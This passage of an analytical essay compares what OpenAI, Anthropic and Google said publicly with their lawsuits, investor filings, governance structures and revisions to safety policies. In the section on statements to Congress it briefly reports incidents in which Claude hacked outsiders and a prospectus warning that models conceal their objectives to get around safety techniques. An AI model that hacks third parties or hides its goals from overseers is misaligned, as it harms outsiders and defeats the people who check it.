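But the defence based on its terms conflicts with what OpenAI was saying elsewhere. It hadn't checked whether young users had permission, and it introduced parental controls and age estimates because a rule in the terms evidently wasn't enough. In its August post about long conversations, OpenAI also admitted a weakness in the product, whereas the misuse defence puts responsibility on the user. The weakness and the misuse could both have contributed to Adam's death, and a court can divide responsibility between them, but a reader of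 the August post wouldn't have expected OpenAI to argue misuse.

The company had more choice about how hard to press the family for evidence. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial, along with photographs and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment". OpenAI may have wanted to find witnesses who knew about his state of mind, but it could have started with a narrower request.

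Defendants can also settle. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company with close ties to Google, agreed to settle several lawsuits over harm to young users. The settlements spared those families a trial, but a private settlement also keeps evidence from the public and doesn't establish what a company believes.

A year after the Raines sued, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, a bill on children and companion chatbots. The bill requires parental controls, age checks, risk assessments and independent audits. ChatGPT already had largely similar parental controls and age checks, but the audits would let outsiders check whether such safeguards work. By then, OpenAI's lobbying on child safety fitted its public statements better than its defence in court did.

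### Subpoenas to critics

OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas to nonprofits are harder to explain as self-defence, because the nonprofits weren't suing it. One subpoena went to Encode, a small group that campaigned for SB 53 and had filed a brief supporting part of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

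Kwon said OpenAI wanted to find out who funded the groups, which is a legitimate aim in a suit brought by a competitor, and Encode had entered the case voluntarily. But two recipients described requests that went beyond what that aim required. Calvin said OpenAI asked for documents about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's claims. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said it wanted to know about every journalist and congressional office his group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

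Even if OpenAI meant only to investigate Musk, small nonprofits had to pay lawyers and consider whether their sources would still talk to them. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. The requests fit poorly with OpenAI's later statement that civil society should help shape the future of AI.

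### Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responded that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. By then it also faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

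That month the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency was looking for possible violations and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be expensive and might change how the company designs its models.

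The inquiry does not establish that either company did anything wrong. Nothing made public so far shows that the commission is punishing Anthropic, and it is investigating OpenAI as well. Anthropic might still reasonably wonder about the commission's motive, since a federal judge found in August that other parts of the government had retaliated against the company.

Consumer protection law could also give the labs' public statements legal consequences. The law forbids companies to mislead customers about a product in ways that affect the customers' decisions, so a lab that advertises safeguards it knows don't work can face penalties even if it never promised to meet a particular standard. This gives companies a reason to be accurate, but it could also lead their lawyers to make safety statements vaguer, because a general expression of concern about AI is much harder to prove false than a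 claim that a chatbot is safe for a 13-year-old.

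## What companies said internally and to investors

Emails, diaries and staff memos can show what executives wanted before anyone prepared a public explanation. Outsiders seldom see these documents unless somebody gains by releasing them. OpenAI's became public mainly because Elon Musk sued the company and each side published what helped its case. Former employees also testified, at least one after joining a rival. Anthropic's fullest account of itself is the prospectus for its share sale, which it wrote knowing that investors could sue over mistakes.

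### OpenAI's founders on openness

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote to Elon Musk and the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He feared that if OpenAI published everything, someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could build an unsafe system. For the time being he favoured sharing "for recruitment purposes". Musk, then co-chair and a major donor, replied "Yup" in agreement.

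OpenAI didn't disclose this expectation until April 2018, when it predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. For more than two years, openness helped OpenAI hire people while its founders privately expected to abandon it. The strategic view predicts this kind of concealed motive. But the email also counts in OpenAI's favour, because Sutskever had already given in private the same safety reason that OpenAI later gave for publishing less.

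OpenAI itself released the email in March 2024 to show that Musk had known and agreed. As a defendant choosing its own exhibits, it had no reason to include messages that would only embarrass it, so the released emails can't show how often the founders discussed openness as a recruiting tool.

### The nonprofit and the money

By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they would need far more money than donors would give. They negotiated with Musk over creating a for-profit company, and he wanted majority ownership and control. The talks failed in September. Altman then wrote to Musk that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

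In November Greg Brockman wrote in his private notes that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were setting up a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". In another note from that year he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

OpenAI still presented itself to the public as a nonprofit. In February 2018 it announced that Musk was leaving the board, saying this would avoid a future conflict with Tesla's work on AI, but didn't mention the fight over control of OpenAI. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit arm, saying it needed to raise billions of dollars, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment.

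Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's notes through the lawsuit and chose which lines to quote. Musk also owns a competitor, xAI, and had reasons to damage OpenAI other than concern for the nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the notes in January 2026 when she decided that the case should go to a jury.

OpenAI responded that Musk had taken the lines out of context. It said the founders were deciding whether to accept terms that would have given him control, and that he had wanted a for-profit himself. The 2017 emails support both claims, but they don't explain away the note about lying, which concerns what the founders could honestly tell a donor. Still, people use diaries to try out thoughts they later reject, and this note shows Brockman worrying about making a false promise.

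The note about $1 billion shows that Brockman's motives were mixed and that the public heard about only one of them. He cared about getting rich, and at the trial he testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion. But a person can want a fortune and also want AI to benefit everyone, so the note doesn't show that the mission was a pretence.

Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in April 2025 saying that the company's leaders had repeatedly told staff how important nonprofit control was, including during recruitment. One of them, Todor Markov, said he had come to see the charter as a way to attract idealistic people without restraining the company. Markov had first-hand knowledge of OpenAI, but he also had a competitor's interest because he worked at Anthropic by then.

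Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo he wrote for OpenAI's independent directors in 2023, in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said under questioning that much of his material had come from another executive, Mira Murati, and that he hadn't checked all of it with the people involved. His testimony is strong evidence that a co-founder distrusted Altman, but weaker evidence about the incidents in the memo.

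The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the decision was based on timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI's founders broke a promise to him or to the public.

### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed giving control of its operations to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have owned shares but no longer run the business. OpenAI said publicly that it needed money from investors who wanted ordinary shares.

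OpenAI reversed the plan in May 2025, saying it had heard from civic leaders and talked with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states. It completed a different restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26% of the company. Investors got ordinary shares without the old cap on returns.

The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's new structure if it met several conditions. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can order the company to halt a release. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

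These conditions are stricter than anything in the 2015 launch announcement, and officials can enforce them. They are poor evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wanted, since they had first proposed giving up nonprofit control. The conditions also depend heavily on the people who apply them. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they could end up supervising their own decisions.

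OpenAI's leaders look more like people who changed their position on funding in stages than people hiding a plan. In 2017 they privately doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money. They said so publicly in 2019, and by 2024 they wanted to remove both the cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit's control. They concealed their doubts mostly in the first stage, when the information would have been most useful to donors and recruits.

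### Anthropic's promises to investors

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start. In June it filed a confidential draft, which gave it "the option to go public", and it published the prospectus on October 26.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company's directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from a week later, uses almost identical wording.

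Directors have a legal duty to balance, but they can give profit a great deal of weight and still comply. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over the balance, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by an AI model who owns no shares can't sue on this ground.

Anthropic was more concrete about releases. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that a team at the company studies whether each new model could help cyberattackers. Anthropic may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Investors who read this can't later claim they were misled if Anthropic gives up sales for safety. But because Anthropic decides case by case, a company that intended never to give up sales could have written the same passage.

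Sharma, who advises international bodies on AI standards, wants investors to ask whether a company could afford to use such powers. He suggests that finance chiefs work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Losing a whole quarter's revenue, which is far more than a delay to one model would cost, would equal about 13% of the $131 billion the company had on hand.

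The longer-term pressure is greater. Rijo also reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic can afford a pause today, but it chose to make promises to suppliers that it can keep only by growing very fast.

### Why a warning to investors proves little

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights the warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also told investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also warned that its ability to measure how well its models behave may decline, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

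Companies have a legal reason to write such passages. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover losses from a company that left something important out of its prospectus, usually without proving that it meant to deceive them. A specific warning is easy to write and gives the company a defence. Almost every well-advised company would therefore disclose a danger it knew about, whether or not it planned to address the danger. In a group of 100 firms, if all 50 sincere ones and 49 of the 50 insincere ones would publish the warning, reading it should raise an observer's estimate of the chance that a firm is sincere from 50% to just under 51%.

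Anthropic's leaders had been warning of human extinction for years, and Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. After saying that in public, he could hardly leave the subject out of a prospectus. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have insisted on the warning anyway, so critics who see it as doom marketing need other evidence.

Risk warnings also tend to emphasize the worst case. In his leaked February memo, Amodei described the public as siding with Anthropic against the Pentagon, but the company warned in the prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. Both statements may be honest, since a lawyer looks for what could go wrong and a chief executive tries to keep up morale.

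Admissions about the past are more useful. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have already got around them. Anthropic also wrote that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Investors could sue over these factual claims if they were false, but the claims don't show what Anthropic will do about the problem.

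### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

The law makes a prospectus most reliable on matters a company can state exactly, such as votes and share classes. After the sale, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders, including the founders, split the other 49.9%.

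Founders of technology companies often keep this kind of control. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's founders would keep their joint vote even if each gave away 98% of their stock, so their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth would barely reduce their control.

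If the founders can't reach a majority, their share is voted in the same proportions as the public's. The arrangement lapses once it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Employees get their own class of shares, which can vote only on certain matters. On this reading, outside investors couldn't force Anthropic to put profit first, and the Trust would need enough employees to agree with it before it could force the founders to put safety first. Employees own valuable stock, but many also joined because of the mission, so it's hard to predict how they would vote.

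The Trust had less power before the sale than its formal rights suggested. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company in early October, when the Trust could choose four of the seven directors but one of its seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, including Amodei, the chief executive, who could break a tie. He could therefore have prevailed over the Trust's directors if the other two had backed him.

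The author, who uses the name loops, also found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let other shareholders override the Trust, and guessed that any such power was in the trust agreement, which was then private. Until Anthropic published the agreement with its prospectus, outsiders could verify little of the company's description of its main safeguard.

The agreement makes it hard for outsiders to hold the Trust to its terms. According to Sharma, to sue, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. If 12 billion shares counted towards the threshold, an outside group would need 1.2 billion, about five times each founder's holding, which Lichtenberg puts at about 240 million ordinary shares. The trustees, the company and the founders' joint company have separate rights to sue.

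OpenAI and Anthropic now each use a body with no shareholders to control a for-profit company, but they give final authority to different people.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The Foundation | The Trust chooses a majority, and the founders control the vote for the rest |
| Who can stop a release? | A Foundation committee, as well as management | The chief executive and a safety officer rule on risk, and in some cases the board and Trust must approve |
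| Who outside the company can enforce the arrangement? | Two attorneys general | Investors with 10% of the relevant votes, held for a year |

Anthropic needs approval from its board and Trust when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the danger anyway. This check is sensible because every lab in a race can make the same argument.

The Trust's membership matters as much as its powers. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. Lichtenberg describes the four sitting trustees as the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None of those careers was in AI safety, though the trustees may be excellent judges of whether a company is well run. Mowshowitz likewise complains that the Trust looks like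 a body for good governance, not AI safety.

### What investors, Congress and critics heard

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted investors to see it as a normal business with a great mission. He complains that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic did use the passive voice, writing that "concerns have been raised" inside the company and elsewhere, without naming its chief executive as one of the people raising them.

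He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. That emphasis is very different from the qualified support for a slowdown that Favaro and Clark expressed in June, but Anthropic hid neither message. Their article also covered how AI was speeding up the company's research, and Mowshowitz found in the prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, but wouldn't slow down alone. Investors and the public could read both documents. Anthropic's mixed motives are mostly public, which makes it easier to criticise than a company that hides them.

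Nathan Calvin of Encode made that criticism in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his list of nine complaints, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up research, and Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". In a long public reply, Amodei said that many of these were consequences of Anthropic's "race to the top", which he thinks works far better from the frontier.

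Amodei also listed acts that he said had cost Anthropic a lot commercially, including its support for SB 53, its biological safeguards, its delay of Mythos, its refusal to sell to companies based in China and its clash with the Pentagon. The safeguards are the best example, because Anthropic loses paying customers over them and gains little publicity. SB 53 and an essay he also cited are weaker examples. The essay cost the company very little, and SB 53 required little new of Anthropic, though he argues that backing it was politically dangerous at the time.

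Anthropic's gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund was far more expensive, worth about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation from earlier in the year. The company kept control because the fund is its own and the shares carry almost no votes.

Two of Calvin's complaints concern what Anthropic told lawmakers, and here its statements to different audiences differ more. After incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, Anthropic wrote to Congress that they were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from that letter. In the prospectus, it warned investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic's choice of words fits its incentives, since a company has more to fear from reassuring investors too much than from doing the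 same with legislators.

The other complaint is about a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Calvin says it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. If he is right, the bill would have given officials a power they could almost never use, although Anthropic had been telling the public that the government should be able to stop dangerous releases. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger in some ways than an existing proposal and weaker in others, and wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

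Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled both the letter and the bill better, and said that a company that never made such mistakes would probably be too cautious. He didn't defend Anthropic by pointing out that a leaked draft may be an opening offer and that whoever leaked it chose which version became public.

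## Whether written promises survived competition

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each rewrote promises that had set them apart from some of their competitors. Because the policies were published, anyone can compare versions to see which words each company removed, and check what its rivals were doing at the time.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among forbidden activities. The new version told customers not to use the service to harm themselves or others. It still gave weapons development as an example of harm but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI made the change quietly, and The Intercept (2024) reported it two days later.

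OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply". According to The Decoder, he wouldn't say whether the ban on harming others covered all military use. According to a fuller explanation in Army Technology, OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and said the old policy had left unclear whether such work was allowed.

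That is believable, but OpenAI could have exempted defensive cybersecurity by name and kept the rest of the ban. Instead, it allowed a much wider range of uses. Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that military analysts could now use the models to interpret data or write code, and that defence technology was a lucrative market.

Pressure from rival AI labs does little to explain OpenAI's decision. Google still had a pledge against weapons work, and Anthropic and Meta did not open their models to US national security agencies until later in 2024. OpenAI seems to have been seeking military business, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

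### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google made its promise in 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts that the company didn't renew its Maven contract and published AI principles. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", Google ruled out weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

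In October 2018, Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles.

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the list. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" meant to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the remaining human rights language "almost meaningless".

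That is harsh, but the change does make the promise much harder to check. Any weapon sale an outsider discovered would have been a breach under the old wording, but Google could now make the same sale after carrying out due diligence.

*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that Google, when asked why it had changed its AI principles, pointed to a blog post arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development". This could explain why Google would arm a democracy's forces, but not why it dropped a line that ruled out surveillance only if it broke international norms.

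Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google dropped the pledge a few weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Trump's inauguration. Competition had also changed since 2018, when the pledge distinguished Google from Amazon and Microsoft. By early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all open to national security work. That July, the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million.

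### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for severe risks and what safeguards it requires. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated the model's risk "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. That version made no exception for what other companies did.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the other developer's.

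OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment is useful because outsiders would otherwise have trouble detecting one. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second one may add little to the total risk. OpenAI would therefore find the condition easiest to meet when it most wanted to use the clause.

Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a careless rival releases a model at 3. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. If every lab adopted the same clause, the least careful lab would set the standard for all of them.

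OpenAI attributed the wider update to being "on the cusp of systems that can do new science" and to the extra planning needed to safeguard stronger models. Competition explains the exception better than these reasons, which support stricter rules. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had released a free model in January that came close to OpenAI's best, and The Decoder noted that the update followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause's critics included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on threats from advanced AI.

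In the same update, OpenAI also said it would publish reports on how it designs safeguards and how well they work, in addition to its existing reports on what its models can do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models but could not yet meet the safety level they required. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government, calls this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

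In a footnote to the 2023 text, Anthropic also wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected to loosen its rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

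The policy changed several times before the main rewrite. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted to a few breaches, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. The same revision added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

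In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On May 14 its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed the security standard for the third level, ASL-3, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. These were employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the files that contain the trained model. Later that month Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into use for the first time.

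Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one would add little to that danger. That may be right, but the company relaxed the standard days before it had to meet it. Version 2.2 still required Anthropic to pause training if a new model needed the ASL-3 security standard and the company hadn't met it.

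On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise with a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On the same day, perhaps by coincidence, Hegseth told Amodei to drop the company's limits on military use, but Anthropic kept them.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons besides the collective action problem it described in the policy: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, Washington had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models, since the think tank RAND had reported that the strictest level of security was "currently not possible". Anthropic pointed out that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily,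 but that it was more honest to give up the promise openly. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

When Anthropic removed the unconditional promise, OpenAI's exception for careless rivals was already ten months old. Anthropic had also warned, in later versions of its policy, that it might lower its requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Both companies had therefore already moved away from the 2023 footnote.

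### What is left of the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still in force on December 2, retains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that can replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

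Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell whether one is. The labs say they are in such a race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision entirely to the company.

The policy's current governance commitments also omit the promise to prepare financially for a pause. Anthropic's commitments to its computing suppliers would make that promise hard to keep.

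In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (posting as thezvi) reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic can answer that the policy always allowed amendments, with the board's approval and after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust. But in 2023 it told readers to expect mostly "incremental" updates, and it calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite". Although Anthropic followed its procedure for changing the promise, people who had relied on the promise can no longer do so.

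### What the scorecards can see

The best-known outside assessments cover more companies but provide less evidence about conduct. The 2025 study of the White House commitments scored each company on the eight promises, using evidence from its public material. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the 16 companies averaged just over 50%. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

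The researchers could give credit only for what they found in public, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its models. A careful company might say little and score badly because describing security measures in detail can help thieves.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris the following February. The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep risks below those thresholds.

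The evaluation nonprofit METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project, which tracks such promises, reported in May that xAI had missed its deadline. xAI published the final version in August.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria from risk management in older dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, although the Seoul commitments seem to require something close to that.

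These scores measure the quality of a company's plan, not whether the company follows it, and they may miss a contradiction between two promises. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, and version 2.2 of its policy cites them. Signatories promised not to build a model if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds, with no exception for careless competitors. Anthropic now says it can't promise to meet its own safety recommendations if competitors don't. It might argue that the commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, but then a company could keep the promise by raising a threshold whenever a model would exceed it.

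A panel of independent experts grades companies in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five other companies got a D or slightly worse. No company got above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The institute campaigns against the race to build such systems, but it published its evidence along with the grades.

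The questionnaire lets the index cover some unpublished practices, such as internal whistleblowing rules, though the experts mostly have to trust the answers. Companies can also earn credit by publishing more even as they promise less. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it removed the unconditional promise to pause and added long risk reports every three to six months. A scorecard that mainly counted disclosures might have given Anthropic a higher score for this change.

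An outsider with access to a company's internal information can see more than the public can. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers of the public report couldn't have checked that. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any such removal.

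### Promises with legal force

Under California's SB 53, the largest developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. They can still change a framework, even to weaken it, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

The companies also keep their legal duties and voluntary commitments in separate documents. OpenAI publishes a Frontier Governance Framework for the California and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. This is convenient when laws differ between places, but it probably also puts the promises most likely to cost a company money in the document that regulators have the least power to enforce.

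### Learning or retreat

A company may revise a promise because it has learned something. Nobody in 2023 knew how to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon, so a rule written then could easily turn out to be useless or too strict. A policy that never changed would suggest that nobody was checking it against experience. But a company can also give these reasons when it is dropping a promise because keeping it would hurt its business.

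The direction of the revisions is a partial check on whether a company changed its rules because it learned something. New knowledge should sometimes show that a rule was too lax, so a company that is learning should tighten its rules as well as loosen them. Timing also matters, because a loosening is more suspicious if it came shortly before the old wording would first have forced the company to give something up than if it came years earlier.

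Suppose that 50% of honest revisions and 90% of self-interested ones loosen a policy. An observer who initially thinks a revision is equally likely to be honest or self-interested would raise the probability of self-interest to 64% after seeing that it loosened the policy. If 20% of honest loosenings and 70% of self-interested ones come just before the old rule would have constrained the lab, a loosening at that moment raises the estimate to 86%.

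The figures for honest changes could well be higher. Companies that start with cautious rules may mostly learn that they can relax them. People also study a rule hardest when they are about to apply it, so honest corrections may cluster just before a rule would bind. If half of honest loosenings came then, the 86% would drop to 72%. Loosening a rule at that point is still a warning sign, but it doesn't prove much on its own.

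The table applies the check to the main cases.

| Revision | What changed | When the old wording would have had a cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Dropped the ban on military use | Possibly at once, and clearly by a contract 17 months later |
| Google, February 2025 | Dropped its list of forbidden uses | From 2018, with a large contract five months after the change |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Added danger thresholds and dropped a deadline for defining tests | Within two months |
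| OpenAI, April 2025 | Added safeguards reports and an exception for careless rivals | When a rival released a dangerous model |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Narrowed its security standard | The same month |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped the unconditional pause and added risk reports | Less than nine months later |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Gave its trustees a say over outside reviews | The change added a duty instead of removing one |

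The two military cases fit retreat better. Neither company explained what it had learned that made the old limits wrong, apart from OpenAI's point about cybersecurity, and neither tightened any comparable limit. Google kept its promise even when that meant giving up a huge contract, then dropped it once its closest rivals were selling to the same customer. A sincere company under competitive pressure might have done the same.

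OpenAI's exception for rivals is harder to judge. It counts in the company's favour that it wrote the exception before needing it and set conditions on its use, but the exception still loosens the company's commitments.

Anthropic's record is harder to classify because it revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, and most versions loosened some commitments and tightened others. In May 2026, for example, it changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The old wording covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team of experts. The new wording sets a higher bar, covering only models that could stand in for a small number of world-leading specialists. But it also includes weapons about as harmful as the COVID-19 pandemic, while the old wording required potential damage far beyond that.

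In May, Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it required itself to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports, but it also reduced the group that must see the full version from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees. Anthropic seems to have tightened its rules about as often as it loosened them.

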